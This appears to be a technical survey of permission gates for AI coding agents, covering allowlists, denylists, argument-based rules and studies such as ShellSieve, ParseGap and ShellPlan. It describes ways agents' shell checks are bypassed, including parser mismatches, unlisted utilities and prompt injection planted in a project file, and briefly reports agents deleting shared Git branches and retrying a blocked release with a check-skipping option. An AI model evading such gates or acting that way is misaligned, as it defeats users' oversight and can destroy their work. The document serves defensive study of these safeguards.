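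This requires knowledge that security teams often don't have. The agencies found that many teams worked separately from the IT staff who could have told them what was normal, and that investigations in large organisations could take several months. They also advise removing software a machine doesn't need, which leaves intruders fewer tools and defenders less activity to sort through.

The guidance is based on professional experience and includes no figures for how much each measure improves detection. The agencies say that no solution can fully prevent or detect this activity, even in organisations that follow the recommended practices.

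### How far the comparison with agents holds

A permission gate has some advantages over an endpoint product. It checks a command before it runs, whereas a SIEM rule usually detects something that has already happened. The gate can also have access to the user's request. If a developer asks an agent to clear out old build files, a deletion in the build folder fits the task and a deletion in the home folder doesn't. An analyst who sees only the process records would have to work out the purpose afterwards. Most endpoint rules lack the information in the request, though it doesn't settle every case, because injected text can make a harmful step look like part of the task.

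Each agent user also deals only with their own agent's false alarms, whereas one security team in the example above had to deal with about 1,000 a day. If an agent runs 500 commands a day behind a gate with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, its user will see one needless stop every two days, which most people would accept. A gate based on command names alone is unlikely to achieve that rate. If a fifth of the agent's commands call dual-use utilities and the gate requires approval for all of them, the user will face 100 approval requests a day, nearly all for harmless commands.

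The gate's task is also harder because a coding agent does much of its work with the interpreters, debuggers and build tools that Microsoft advises blocking. Blocking them works for employees who never write software, but an agent without them could not build or test the code it edits. Microsoft allows an exception for necessary programs, but for a coding agent that exception would cover many of the riskiest ones.

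Baselines of normal use are also less helpful for agents. CISA and its partners expect automated tools to have predictable limits, such as fixed hours, known machines and a defined set of accounts. An agent is automated too, but it writes new commands for each task. It may run a program for the first time because a project needs it, and a program that is normal in one repository may be strange in another. Opening a shell is a warning sign on an office worker's computer, but an agent does it as part of its job. The agent also often runs under the developer's own account during the developer's working hours, so the account and time of day don't help either.

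Endpoint products often have more definite information about what a command will run than a gate that reads the command line before the shell expands it. Uetz and colleagues point out that the events they analysed come from the kernel, immediately before or after the operating system performs an action. By then, most disguises in the command must have been undone, or the action would not work.

Endpoint defences and agent permission gates are also both weakened by public rules. An attacker who knows that a company uses Sigma can test an attack against its rules beforehand, and CISA and its partners advise organisations to limit access to their defensive settings. Many agent harnesses are open source, and others describe their permission rules in public documentation, so someone who plants instructions for an agent can study the gate first. The agent can also get past a text-based rule by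 accident. After a refusal, it may propose a different command with the same effect, which the rule may not match.

The reason allowlisting fails also applies to agents, because a genuine program can do harm on any operating system and without a skilled attacker. The percentages from these studies don't apply to agents, because they come mostly from Windows, from malicious commands and from products or rules that have since changed.

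Removing unneeded tools seems to be the easiest part of the agencies' advice to apply to agents. A team can run an agent in an environment that contains only the programs one project requires, which leaves fewer functions to misuse. The benefit is limited if the project needs a general-purpose interpreter. Python can read, write and delete files and open network connections, so an agent with Python can still do those jobs without the separate utilities, though less conveniently.

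## Lists of command names

To apply a name-based rule, a permission gate takes the program's name from the proposed command and looks it up in its lists. It can do this quickly, without analysing options or file names, and a team can read a list in a few minutes and agree on it.

Permission systems differ in what they treat as a command's name. According to OpenAI, a Codex rule gives the words a command must begin with. A rule containing only `git` therefore covers everything Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, can do, while `git status` covers one function. For programs like Git, the second word, or subcommand, largely determines what the program does. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how many words identify a command. It treats `git commit` as a unit, so a user who chooses "always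 allow" for a commit doesn't also approve the rest of Git. Longer names don't help with `find`, `sort` or `curl`, because these programs have no subcommands and their options determine what they do.

The harnesses in that study ship very different lists:

| Harness | What it ships |
|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | An allowlist of reading commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep` |
| Hermes | 47 patterns for dangerous commands, and 12 more that it always refuses |
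| OpenCode | No list of dangerous commands; most commands inside the project run by default |
| Pi | No list; an example extension asks before a few dangerous commands |

Users then add entries as they work. According to Anthropic, when a user approves a shell command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves a rule for later sessions in the same repository. Codex can propose a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI tells users to review the proposed rule carefully before accepting it.

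### One verdict for two different calls

Suppose a policy permits one invocation of a program and forbids another. A name-based rule checks only the command name, which is the same for both, so it must return the same verdict. Allowing both produces a false allow, and refusing both produces a needless stop. Asking about both still causes a needless stop for the permitted call, and the approver has to tell the two apart.

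Adding more names to the list doesn't fix this, because every call to a given command still gets the same verdict. Choosing verdicts at random doesn't fix it either, since a rule that allowed half the calls to `find` would block some harmless calls and allow some harmful ones. A rule can avoid both errors only if it uses more information than the command's name.

The cost of this limit depends on how often the program does harm. Let *q* be the share of its calls that are harmful, *H* the cost of one false allow and *S* the cost of one needless stop. Allowing every call costs *qH* per call on average. Stopping every call costs (1 − *q*)*S*, because only the harmless calls count as needless stops. A name-based rule that makes the better choice therefore costs, per call:

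min(*qH*, (1 − *q*)*S*)

If both kinds of error matter, this is zero only when *q* is 0 or 1. A name-based rule works well for `whoami`, which only prints the current account, and for a program that formats disks, which a coding agent almost never has a good reason to run. For dual-use utilities, *q* falls between these extremes.

Suppose an agent runs `find` 1,000 times and 5 of the runs delete files the user wanted to keep. *H* is the loss from allowing one of those 5 runs, and *S* is the loss from stopping one of the others. If *S* is 1, allowing every run causes a loss of 5*H*, and stopping every run causes a loss of 995. The two losses are equal when *H* is 199.

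| Cost of one false allow (*H*) | Allow all 1,000 runs | Stop all 1,000 runs | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 995 | Allow |
| 199 | 995 | 995 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 995 | Stop |

If each needless stop takes the user ten seconds, an *H* of 199 equals about 33 minutes of work. A user who would lose more than that to a mistaken deletion is better off stopping every run of `find`, but will then spend about two and three-quarter hours on harmless runs to prevent five harmful ones. A rule that could identify those five would prevent the harm without the needless stops.

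Stopping a command is the better choice when *H*/*S* exceeds (1 − *q*)/*q*. If only one run in 10,000 were harmful, a false allow would have to be more than 9,999 times as bad as a needless stop to justify stopping the command. This may be why so many ordinary utilities end up on allowlists. Each one rarely does harm, but the interruptions are visible every day.

The calculation treats asking as equivalent to refusing, which is right only if the approver catches every harmful call and a question inconveniences the user as much as a refusal. *H* is also an average, and emptying one home folder can do more harm than losing a hundred build files. The most serious problem is that *q* describes past behaviour, so the formula is a better guide to mistakes than to attacks. Prompt injection can change the agent's behaviour at once, because an attacker who steers the agent will choose the harmful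 use of whatever program the list allows.

### An allowlist admits every use of a program

Allowlists and denylists fail in different ways, and MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has a separate entry for each. *CWE-183*, which dates from 2006, covers allowlists that admit an unsafe input. In one recorded case, an automated build system's allowlist included unsafe elements, which let users bypass restrictions on scripts. *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs* covers denylists with missing entries.

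Every dual-use utility on an allowlist of program names is an unsafe input of this kind. Administrators have the same problem with `sudo`, where one listed program that can start a shell is enough to give a user full control. Debian Linux's `sudo` manual advises administrators not to list such programs, but says there are so many, including editors, pagers and mail programs, that limiting users to the rest is "often unworkable".

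A team could exclude from its agent's allowlist every program that can start another program or overwrite a file, but the agent would then have to ask permission for much of its routine work.

### Interpreters on allowlists

Interpreters are the extreme case. An entry for Python permits any program that the agent can write in Python, unlike an entry for `find`, which permits a fixed set of functions documented in its manual. The share of harmful calls to an interpreter depends almost entirely on code that doesn't exist until the agent writes it.

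The code that a command runs may not appear in the command itself. An agent can write a script to a file, run it, edit it, and run it again with the same command. A rule that allowed the first run would also allow the second.

Some programs that don't look like interpreters can also run other commands. Package managers can run scripts that a project defines in its settings. Some developer tools prepare an environment and then run whatever command follows their name. In Claude Code's documentation, Anthropic warns that a rule allowing one of these tools with any arguments also allows any command after it, including a deletion, and advises users to write a separate rule for each inner command they want to allow.

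Harness developers have tried to correct allowlists that users made too broad. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a language model reviews actions in the user's place. Because actions that match an allow rule can skip this review, Claude Code drops broad allow rules when a user turns the mode on. These include rules for unrestricted shell access, for interpreters such as Python, Node and Ruby with any arguments, and for package managers' run commands. Claude Code keeps narrow rules, such as one for running a code formatter. Anthropic says many users had added the broad rules for convenience, and that leaving them active would hide "the commands most capable of causing damage" from the reviewing model.

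Anthropic calls this selection best-effort and says "any list will inevitably be incomplete". The correction is in effect a denylist applied to the user's allowlist, much like the blocklist Microsoft recommends on top of application allowlisting. An interpreter the developers didn't think of would stay on the allowlist.

On Windows, AppLocker can control PowerShell scripts and batch files as well as programs. According to Microsoft, this works only if the interpreter checks code with AppLocker before running it and enforces the result. Many interpreters don't, so AppLocker cannot control Perl scripts or Office macros, for example. If a gate only checks command lines, the interpreters it allows don't check code with it before running that code.

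The research design in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) allows interpreters only when the sandbox around executed commands is active. An interpreter is still on the list, but its name no longer counts as evidence that the code it runs is safe. The sandbox provides the protection, and the list only ensures that the sandbox is on.

### A denylist misses other programs

A denylist names programs, but the user usually wants to prevent an effect. A rule that blocks `rm`, the standard command for removing files, doesn't stop `find` from deleting them. Whoever writes the list has to think of every program on the computer that could have the unwanted effect, and revise the list whenever somebody installs another one.

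The `sudo` manual warns about rules that permit everything except certain commands. A user can run a renamed copy of a forbidden program or start a shell from inside an editor, so the manual calls such restrictions "advisory at best".

A denylist with gaps can still refuse harmless work. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research project whose deny rules kept a coding agent away from certain files. Over seven weeks in June and July 2026, the harness refused 64 commands. In 54 of these cases, it refused a whole line of chained commands because just one of them contained text that a rule guarded against. Most of these lines either changed folder and then transferred files, or removed an old build folder and then ran a rebuild.

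None of the 64 refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files, and most came from unrelated rules. The rate was modest, about nine a week, but all the refusals came from a single project, and the record would be different for a project that edited its protected files every day.

### How complete real denylists are

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) measures how often the denylists that people write for agents have gaps. Chen and Lin consider the denylist the most important of the three lists because it contains commands that should never run, and because users approve most commands on the ask list without much thought.

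To measure gaps, the researchers needed to define what a list is supposed to block, which they call an operation. An operation is a change in the computer's state, written as a function *o* that turns the state *s* before a command into the state *o*(*s*) after it. A command performs the operation if running it with suitable arguments produces that change, whatever method it uses. For example, a file viewer and a file comparison program perform the same operation if both print the same file.

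A denylist blocks an operation if it matches at least one command that performs it. The block is complete if the list matches every command on the computer that can perform the operation, and incomplete otherwise. Operations that the list doesn't block aren't counted, because whoever wrote it may not mind them. But someone who blocks one way of reading a password file probably wants to prevent all of them.

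One list in the study has six rules that stop an agent from using `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` or `grep` on `.env` files, which hold settings and often passwords. Most developers would think of these programs for viewing or searching text. Other programs on the same computer, which people use mainly for other tasks, can also print a file's contents, so the list doesn't block every way to read the files.

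Chen and Lin built ShellSieve to find such programs automatically. For each command, a language model read the manual page, the help text and any entry in GTFOBins, a catalogue of Unix programs that attackers use. The model then proposed arguments with which the command might perform one of seven file operations. The command had to perform the operation without help from other commands in a chain.

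ShellSieve then tested each proposal by running it in a sandbox. To test reading, it put unique text in a file and checked whether the command's output contained that text. For writing, the text had to appear in the target file, and for deletion, the file had to be gone. If a proposal failed, the language model received the error and could revise the proposal up to five times. The researchers chose this method over having a second language model judge the proposals, because the second model could make the same mistakes as the first. Every reported gap therefore comes from a command that had the stated effect when it ran.

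The 1,709 lists came from the settings files of public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and contained 13,332 rules, about eight per list. Of the lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code (drawn at random from 24,453 repositories), 573 were for OpenCode and 136 were for Codex. Most came from small projects, and only 11 from projects with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block an operation did so incompletely, depending on the operation. When Chen and Lin divided the lists by project popularity, the rate stayed above 44.4% for every operation in every group. It stayed above 46.2% when they divided the lists by agent. The most popular projects had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, but 11 lists are too few to establish that popular projects write better ones. They also found a gap in a denylist that ships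 with a widely used agent, so professional maintenance doesn't guarantee a complete list.

Closing the gaps would take a lot of work. The researchers counted how many commands each incomplete list would have to add to block an operation fully:

| File operation | Commands to add, on average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Read (print the contents) | 217 | 200 to 222 |
| Create | 98 | 63 to 180 |
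| Write | 97 | 5 to 106 |
| Delete | 54 | 38 to 58 |
| Copy | 39 | 27 to 40 |
| Change owner or group | 11 | 7 to 12 |
| Change access permissions | 3 | 1 to 13 |

The average for reading is about 27 times the length of a typical list. A complete list of bare names would also be impractical, because an agent needs many of those 217 programs for ordinary work. Refusing all of them would replace the false allows with many needless stops, as the cost formula predicts. But for changing permissions, three more entries on average would be enough, so a denylist can be practical for blocking an effect that few programs can produce.

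### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. The simplest is that the people who write the lists don't know the missing commands exist. The researchers ranked commands with Debian's Popularity Contest, which collects data from volunteers about the software on their computers. For six of the seven operations, the less popular a command was, the more likely it was to get past the lists. For deletion, popularity made almost no difference.

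List authors may also leave a versatile command unlisted on purpose, because blocking it would stop its harmless uses. To test this, the researchers compared 35 commands that could perform several of the seven operations with 109 that could perform only one. The versatile commands got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for the others. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006), though the effect was small by the usual convention.

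This result is consistent with deliberate omission but doesn't establish it. The researchers counted how many lists failed to block each command and added the counts across all seven operations, so a command that could perform several operations had more chances to get past a list, whatever the list's author intended. Nobody asked the list authors why they had left commands out. The comparison was also missing some commands, since it covered only 144 and one list would have needed 222 to block reading.

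The researchers rejected a third explanation, that list authors miss commands whose relevant function is hidden. They judged each command's apparent purpose from its TLDR page, a community-written summary of its most common uses. If hidden functions were the main cause, gaps should have been more frequent among commands whose summary didn't mention the operation. Instead, 40.1% of the commands whose summary mentioned the operation got past lists, compared with 5.7% of those whose summary didn't.

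These rates are proportions of the commands in each group, not shares of all missed commands. If the summaries of 100 commands mention an operation and those of 1,000 don't, then at the study's rates the lists would miss about 40 commands with a documented function and 57 with a hidden one. Hidden functions could therefore account for many gaps, even though such gaps are less frequent within their group. The finding does show that list authors overlook many commands whose summaries openly describe the operation, so reading short documentation more carefully would help.

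### What the study can't settle

Many rules in the study's lists match patterns in the command text, such as a program's name followed by a type of file, rather than the name alone. The percentages therefore apply to denylists as people write them, and we can't tell from them how much of the problem comes from looking only at names. Text patterns evidently don't solve the denylist's problem, since a rule that checks the file name after `cat` still applies only to `cat`.

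The researchers didn't test network effects, such as sending a file to another computer, because that would have required simulated servers. These effects are among the main harms a user might want to block. All the tests ran on a single Debian 13.5 image with its default utilities, so the number of commands to add would differ on a Mac or on a developer's computer with more software. The language model probably missed some commands too, so the true number of gaps on that image is at least as high as the reported number.

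A list also counts as incomplete whether it misses one command or 200. The study didn't measure how often agents use the missing commands. A command that isn't on the denylist may still need the user's approval, or may run inside a sandbox that prevents the effect. The findings apply most directly to users who rely on the denylist alone.

### What lists can still stop

Course slides from UT Austin call deny patterns "guardrails against accidents", and preventing accidents is the best argument for keeping them. An agent that makes a mistake isn't looking for a gap in the list, so it will usually write the command that most developers would write, which the list's author is also most likely to have included. Anthropic similarly says that a deny rule in Claude Code "covers the invocation Claude usually produces" but isn't a security boundary around the program.

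Chen and Lin's finding about popularity supports this defence. If lists mostly miss obscure commands, they mostly miss the ones an agent is less likely to use by accident. Popularity made almost no difference for deletion commands, though, and accidental deletion is what many users worry about most.

Lists work best when they are short and cover actions with hardly any legitimate use. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, always refuses commands that match 12 patterns, including formatting a disk, deleting the entire file system and shutting the computer down. It refuses them even when the user has turned approvals off, and it fixes the approvals setting at startup so that planted instructions can't change it later. According to Anthropic, allow rules in Claude Code similarly can't approve deletions of critical folders that it recognises. Almost every call that fits these descriptions is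 harmful, so refusing them all blocks very little legitimate work. Several of the patterns have to match more than the program's name, because `rm` has many ordinary uses.

Denylists can also stop attackers who reuse a known method without changing it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) presents a denylist in which each pattern is based on a type of attack on the software that developers download and build on. One pattern matches commands that send a downloaded script straight to a shell, as in the 2021 compromise of Codecov, a code-testing service. Another matches programs that detach themselves and keep running in the background. Like the Sigma rules that Uetz and colleagues tested, such patterns can miss a rewritten command, but they take little computation to run.

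Another reason to use allowlists is speed. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company lets common harmless commands run without approval and can block specific dangerous ones or require approval for them. Its examples include commands that only view proposed code changes or report on running servers. These examples specify the subcommand as well as the program, which keeps the permission narrow.

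Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared Git server. No sensible denylist of bare command names would have blocked Git, because coding agents need it for almost every task. The log also inspired an example in which a check blocks an agent from releasing software, and the agent tries again with an option that skips the check. An agent that responds to a denylist in the same way may soon reach a command that the list's author didn't think of. Only tests of whole harnesses, such as those by Zhu and colleagues, can show how often this matters in practice.

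An attacker can search for gaps more systematically, especially since many teams store their denylist with the project's code. Chen and Lin's evaluation of all 1,709 lists took three hours and cost $25 in language-model use.

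## Rules that read the arguments

A rule that reads arguments can distinguish a `find` command that lists files from one that deletes them, because the difference is in the words after the program's name. Such a rule may check one extra word or describe every option and operand the program can receive. A more detailed rule can make finer distinctions, but the gate then has to interpret more of the command exactly as the shell and the program will.

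### Prefixes and subcommands

The simplest of these rules match only the first few words of a command and ignore the rest. One of OpenAI's example rules for Codex requires approval before any command that starts with `gh pr view`, which uses GitHub's command-line program to display a proposed code change. Rule writers can list alternatives for a word, so that one rule covers both viewing and listing, and can include sample commands that the rule should or shouldn't match. Codex checks these samples when it loads the rule.

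One of OpenAI's sample commands has an option between `pr` and `view`. The command still displays the change, but the rule doesn't match it because the words are no longer in the required order. A miss like this usually causes a needless stop in an allow rule, but it can cause a false allow in a deny rule.

Claude Code's rules use an asterisk as a wildcard for any text, including spaces, so the position of the asterisk determines how much a rule permits. An asterisk after `git log` permits any use of that subcommand. If the asterisk replaces the subcommand, the rule permits everything Git can do, and Claude Code warns the user about it at startup. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses regular expressions, a more flexible notation for text patterns. An example in Zed's *Tool Permissions* allows three subcommands of `cargo`, the build tool for the Rust language, and asks about other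 terminal commands by default. The pattern ends after the subcommand, so it also accepts any options that follow.

When a user selects "Allow always", OpenCode uses its dictionary of command lengths to decide how much that approves. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, selecting it for `git status --short` may save a rule that covers all later `git status` commands. The saved rule can't override a deny rule the user has configured. The dictionary is a table in OpenCode's source code. OpenCode looks for the longest run of opening words in the command that has an entry, and the entry gives the number of words to keep in the rule.

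| Entry | Words to keep | Example | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | 1 | `cat file.txt` | `cat` |
| `git` | 2 | `git checkout main` | `git checkout` |
| `git remote` | 3 | `git remote add origin` | `git remote add` |
| `npm run` | 3 | `npm run dev` | `npm run dev` |
| `aws` | 3 | `aws s3 ls` | `aws s3 ls` |

A language model generated the table, and OpenCode's developers left the prompt in the source code. The model's instructions were to cover the most common commands across many programming languages, to count subcommands but never options, and to add a longer entry only when its number differs from the shorter entry's.

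`cat`, `cp` and `rm` have no subcommands, so the table keeps only their names, and a saved approval for one of them amounts to a name-based rule. `find`, `sort` and `curl` have no entries. For a program without an entry, the code that introduced the table keeps every word of the command, so the approval stays close to the command the user saw. But a test added with the same code passes only if just the first word is kept, which would extend the approval to every use of the program.

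### Forbidden options and permitted forms

A prefix can't separate the uses of `find`, because the arguments that determine what it does come after the folder name and in almost any order. A rule for `find` has to examine the whole argument list. It can block listed forms and allow everything else, or allow only listed forms.

Claude Code keeps a list of `find` forms that a general allow rule doesn't cover. They include commands that delete files, write files, run programs or read the list of places to search from a file. A user who often needs one of these deletions can approve that exact command. Anthropic notes that this fails if the command contains an asterisk, because Claude Code would treat the asterisk as a wildcard in the rule. The user then has to approve the command each time or write a script that makes the decision.

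The first policy engine for Codex came closer to a list of permitted forms. OpenAI's *codex-execpolicy-legacy* describes its four verdicts. A command could be safe or forbidden, or it could match a rule but need a further decision based on the files it would write. If the engine couldn't establish that a command was safe, it marked the command unverified and left the decision to the user. A rule for such an engine has to describe what each argument does. For `cp`, which copies files, it has to state that the program reads some of the named files and writes to another.

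Suppose two people each write a rule for `find`. The first person allows every call except those that delete files or run a program, but forgets that `find` can also write its results to a file. The second person allows `find` only to search a folder inside the project, filter by file name and type, and print to the screen, but forgets that people often search by file size.

| Call to `find` | First rule: forbidden forms | Second rule: permitted forms |
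|---|---|---|
| List files by name | Allows it | Allows it |
| Delete the matches | Stops it | Stops it |
| Write the results over an existing file | False allow | Stops it |
| List files above a certain size | Allows it | Needless stop |

The first author's oversight can let the agent destroy a file, and nobody may notice until somebody needs it, whereas the second author's oversight produces an approval request, where the user can see which form the rule is missing.

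In general, let *U* be the set of all calls a program accepts and *H* the harmful ones among them. A rule with a list *F* of forbidden forms allows every call in *U* outside *F*, so its false allows are the members of *H* missing from *F*. A rule with a list *P* of permitted forms makes a false allow only if a member of *H* is in *P*. Leaving a harmful call out of *F* therefore adds a false allow, but leaving a call out of *P* never does. If a new version of the program adds an option, the first rule allows the new calls automatically, while the second doesn't because *P* hasn't changed. Chen and Lin make the same point about denylists, which protect only against what their writers thought to list.

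A list of permitted forms can still be wrong. Its author may include a form that does more than the manual suggests, or the gate may mistake a harmful call for a permitted one. The list also takes work, because somebody has to read each program's manual carefully and describe the program before an agent can use it freely. Prefix rules take less effort, since anyone can write one by copying the start of a command, and a harness can propose one automatically. This may be why OpenAI moved towards less detail. In the change note *execpolicy v2* (2025), OpenAI introduced the newer engine with prefix rules only and promised that "a richer language will follow".

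### One command, three interpretations

A permitted form protects the user only if the command that runs is the one the gate checked. In most harnesses, the gate parses the command text and, if it approves the command, passes the original text to a shell. The shell parses the text again, expands it and starts a program, which then interprets its arguments. The gate, the shell and the program each have their own rules, so a harmful call can pass if the gate interprets it differently from the shell or the program.

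The gate can split a line into commands differently from the shell. If the gate parses a line as one harmless command and the shell parses it as two, the second runs unchecked. The words within a command can also differ, because the shell expands them after the gate has checked the command. Some of the text the shell inserts comes from the project folder, where an attacker may have chosen the file names.

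According to Anthropic, Claude Code accepts an unquoted wildcard without asking in read-only programs such as `ls`, which have no options that can write a file. It asks first with `find`, `sort`, `sed` and `git`, because the shell might replace the wildcard with a file name that the program would interpret as an option. The file names in most projects are harmless, but Claude Code can't confirm this from the command text alone.

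Redirection causes a similar problem because a rule that allows `git commit` covers the program and its arguments, but the shell might also send the output to a file the rule doesn't cover. Claude Code therefore checks that file separately against the user's rules for editing files. If the command changes folder first, a relative file name may refer to a different file, so Claude Code asks the user when it can't work out the location. It also asks when a command enters another folder and then runs Git, since the folder can contain scripts that Git runs automatically.

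Even when the gate and the shell split a command into the same words, the program can interpret those words differently from the gate. In `head -n 5 notes.txt`, the `5` is the value of the option `-n` and sets how many lines `head` prints. A gate that didn't record that `-n` takes a value would treat `5` as a file name. The mistake is harmless here, but with another program it could hide an output file or make an option look like an ordinary word. Many programs also accept shortened option names and combined one-letter options. To check the arguments, a gate has to reproduce these conventions for each program.

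Some of the information a rule needs isn't in the command. Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict arguments "fragile" and gives the example of limiting `curl` to one website. The rule stops matching if an option comes before the address, if the address uses HTTPS instead of HTTP, or if a variable holds the address. A website can also redirect a request to another site, which the gate can't detect from the command's text. Anthropic suggests denying the shell's network programs and giving the model a separate tool for fetching web pages, with rules based on the site's domain name.

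A cautious gate can stop commands it can't fully parse. Claude Code asks for approval in that case, and always asks if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), a study of an open-source agent, recommends refusing certain commands that a gate can't parse reliably. It says gates should expand shortened option names before applying a rule and, when one program file contains many utilities, identify the one that will run. It also suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the harness starts allowed programs directly from a list of arguments, without a shell.

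### How ParseGap compares verdicts with effects

Security problems often arise because a gate and a shell interpret the same command differently. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 public advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass coding agents' shell approval. Ten mainstream agents accounted for 58, and a single open-source agent for the other 113. These counts show that vendors have repeatedly had to repair this kind of gate, but they are a poor way to rank products because they depend on how hard people look for faults.

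Li also tested the current gates of eight coding agents with a system called ParseGap. ParseGap gives each command to the agent's unmodified gate and records the verdict. Separately, it runs the same command with Bash in an isolated container without network access. It records which programs start and which files change, then restores the project folder for the next test. If the gate allowed a command whose recorded effects break the policy, ParseGap counts a false allow.

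Comparing verdicts with observed effects removes the need to judge whether a command looks dangerous. Li counted only commands that had a prohibited effect when they ran, because a malformed command may get past a gate and then do nothing.

The main policy, for read-only work, allowed 18 utilities for inspecting files and the system, six Git subcommands that report information, and restricted uses of `find` and the text editor `sed`. It prohibited making any lasting change to a file and starting any program not on the list. Li expressed this policy in each product's settings as closely as possible.

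| Test set | Commands with a prohibited effect | Share allowed, lowest to highest gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from published advisories | 33 | 6% to 64% |
| Combinations of shell syntax | 405 | 1.5% to 56% |
| Attack templates | 968 | 0.9% to 46% |
| Automatically generated variations | 2,685 | 3.6% to 49% |
| Documented features of allowed utilities | 55 | 16% to 85% |
| Changes to the project's own files | 28 | 14% to 96% |

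Li traced the failures to 17 root causes. Seven were disagreements about parsing. Five concerned program arguments, environment settings or redirections that the gates didn't check properly. One came from the order in which a gate applied its rules, and two came from sandboxing or risk classification. The remaining two were permissive default settings for running an agent without a user present. Li reported the newly found defects to the vendors and other maintainers on 22 November 2026 under a 90-day disclosure period, and withheld the exact inputs for those not yet fixed.

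The results for parsing vary widely. Five of the eight gates allowed 4% or less of the commands in the syntax test, so careful parsing clearly helps. But a careful gate still depends on its parser. A fault in one parsing library affected the two products that share it.

Better parsing helped much less with the 55 utility cases. These used only programs on the allowlist, in ways their manuals describe. The gate and the shell split the input into the same commands, and the prohibited effect came from what the program did with its arguments or environment settings. Every gate allowed some of these cases, from 9 of the 55 in the strictest to 47 in the most permissive. Three of the five gates that did well on syntax allowed more than 70% of the utility cases.

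One gate had hand-written guards that checked the arguments and file locations for individual programs. It still allowed 20 of the 55 cases because the guards didn't cover every harmful use. A list of permitted options would have stopped a use that its author had never heard of.

Li also ran the same 968 attack templates under a looser policy that combined a broad allowlist with a denylist. Six gates allowed more templates than they had under the read-only policy, and two allowed the same number. The highest rate for any gate rose from 46% to 87%. Some of the additional approvals may have been correct, because Li had selected the templates for breaking the read-only policy, and the looser policy permitted some actions that the read-only policy prohibited.

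To test whether these failures occur in complete agents, Li ran the products with two language models. In 66 trials, covering seven of the eight agents, the user's rules should have prevented the effect. The effect still occurred in 56. The model declined to run the command in six, and the gate stopped it in four. Li's prompts asked for the command directly, so the results show that the failures can happen in working products, but not how often they happen in normal use.

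Prompt injection produced similar failures. Li planted instructions in a project's introductory file and tested two agents with the same two models. The prohibited effect occurred in 12 of 18 trials, with one model accounting for all nine of its trials and the other for three of nine. The difference between the models shows that when the gate offers no protection, an agent's safety can depend on whether the model refuses.

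ParseGap doesn't cover every coding agent, because Li excluded closed products whose terms prohibit automated testing. Li also ran every test on Linux. Li chose or generated the attacks in the test sets, so a gate that allowed 40% of them wouldn't necessarily allow 40% of the harmful commands an agent might propose.

### How ShellPlan removes the second parse

Li's remedy, ShellPlan, is a gate that also runs the command. It works out the command's structure once, checks that structure, and runs it without giving the text to a shell. It processes a command in four steps:

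1. **Compile.** ShellPlan converts the text into a plan, a structured description of each program, its arguments, its variable assignments and its redirections. It accepts only part of Bash's syntax, including sequences of commands, pipelines that pass one program's output to the next, and commands nested inside others. Anything else goes to an approver.
2. **Check.** Every program in the plan must be on the allowlist, and its options and operands must fit a list of permitted forms. Under the read-only policy, the plan can redirect output only to a special file that discards it.
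3. **Expand and check again.** ShellPlan replaces variables and wildcards itself. It then repeats the checks on the resulting arguments, so that a file name can't turn into a forbidden option unnoticed.
4. **Run.** It confirms that each program file lies outside the project folder, where an attacker might have planted a substitute. It then asks the operating system to start that program with exactly the arguments it has checked.

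For `find src -name '*.py'`, the plan would contain one program, `find`, and three arguments. ShellPlan would check `-name '*.py'` against the forms it permits for `find`, then start `find` with those three arguments. If the call also contained an action that deletes files, ShellPlan would send it for approval.

The permitted forms cover 20 core utilities. Git needs an extra check because a project's Git settings can name other programs for Git to run. ShellPlan starts Git only if every setting in every repository in the project folder is on a list of harmless settings.

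Both the single parse and the lists of permitted forms are necessary. An early version of ShellPlan without the lists allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases, more than the product with hand-written guards did. It ran exactly the programs and arguments it had approved, but some of those arguments were harmful.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about the design. Under the single-interpretation theorem, if ShellPlan can't compile a command or the policy doesn't allow it, ShellPlan starts none of the command's programs and opens none of the files in its redirections. If the policy does allow the command, ShellPlan itself starts only programs from the plan that have passed the checks. In either case, it may also run a few fixed, read-only tests of its own, and it never passes any of the command text to a shell.

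The proof relies on the fact that ShellPlan's code starts a program from the plan in only one place, after the checks. A command can contain another command, but the inner one has a smaller plan, so the same argument applies to it, and so on until no nested commands remain. The theorem covers what ShellPlan starts, but not what a program does afterwards.

The effect-containment theorem shows that, if every program in a plan is one of the specified utilities, the only processes that start are the plan's programs, ShellPlan's own tests and helper programs that trusted settings call for. Apart from any files those helpers write, the only files written are permitted redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` creates and an index that Git refreshes when it reports on a project.

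This theorem needs two assumptions. First, the attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files in the project. The environment variables ShellPlan inherits, the user's settings outside the project and the installed programs must all be trustworthy. Second, the specified utilities behave as described in the lists of permitted forms. They must interpret their options the same way ShellPlan does, write no unexpected files and start no unexpected programs.

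The second assumption concerns other people's software, so Li tested it. In a scan of 1,213 options, ShellPlan matched the installed programs on whether each option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round had found nine mismatches. Li also tried all 85 permitted Git settings with nine subcommands, and no unexpected program started in any of the 765 runs. These results apply to the versions Li tested, and an update to a utility could change its behaviour.

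Reviews of two earlier versions of ShellPlan found 14 security faults, even though Li had designed it to avoid this kind of error. In tests of the specified utilities, none of 21 new attacks succeeded against the third version, but the review found one gap in the mode that allows writing to the project. The proofs cover the design, but a programming mistake can still make the software depart from it.

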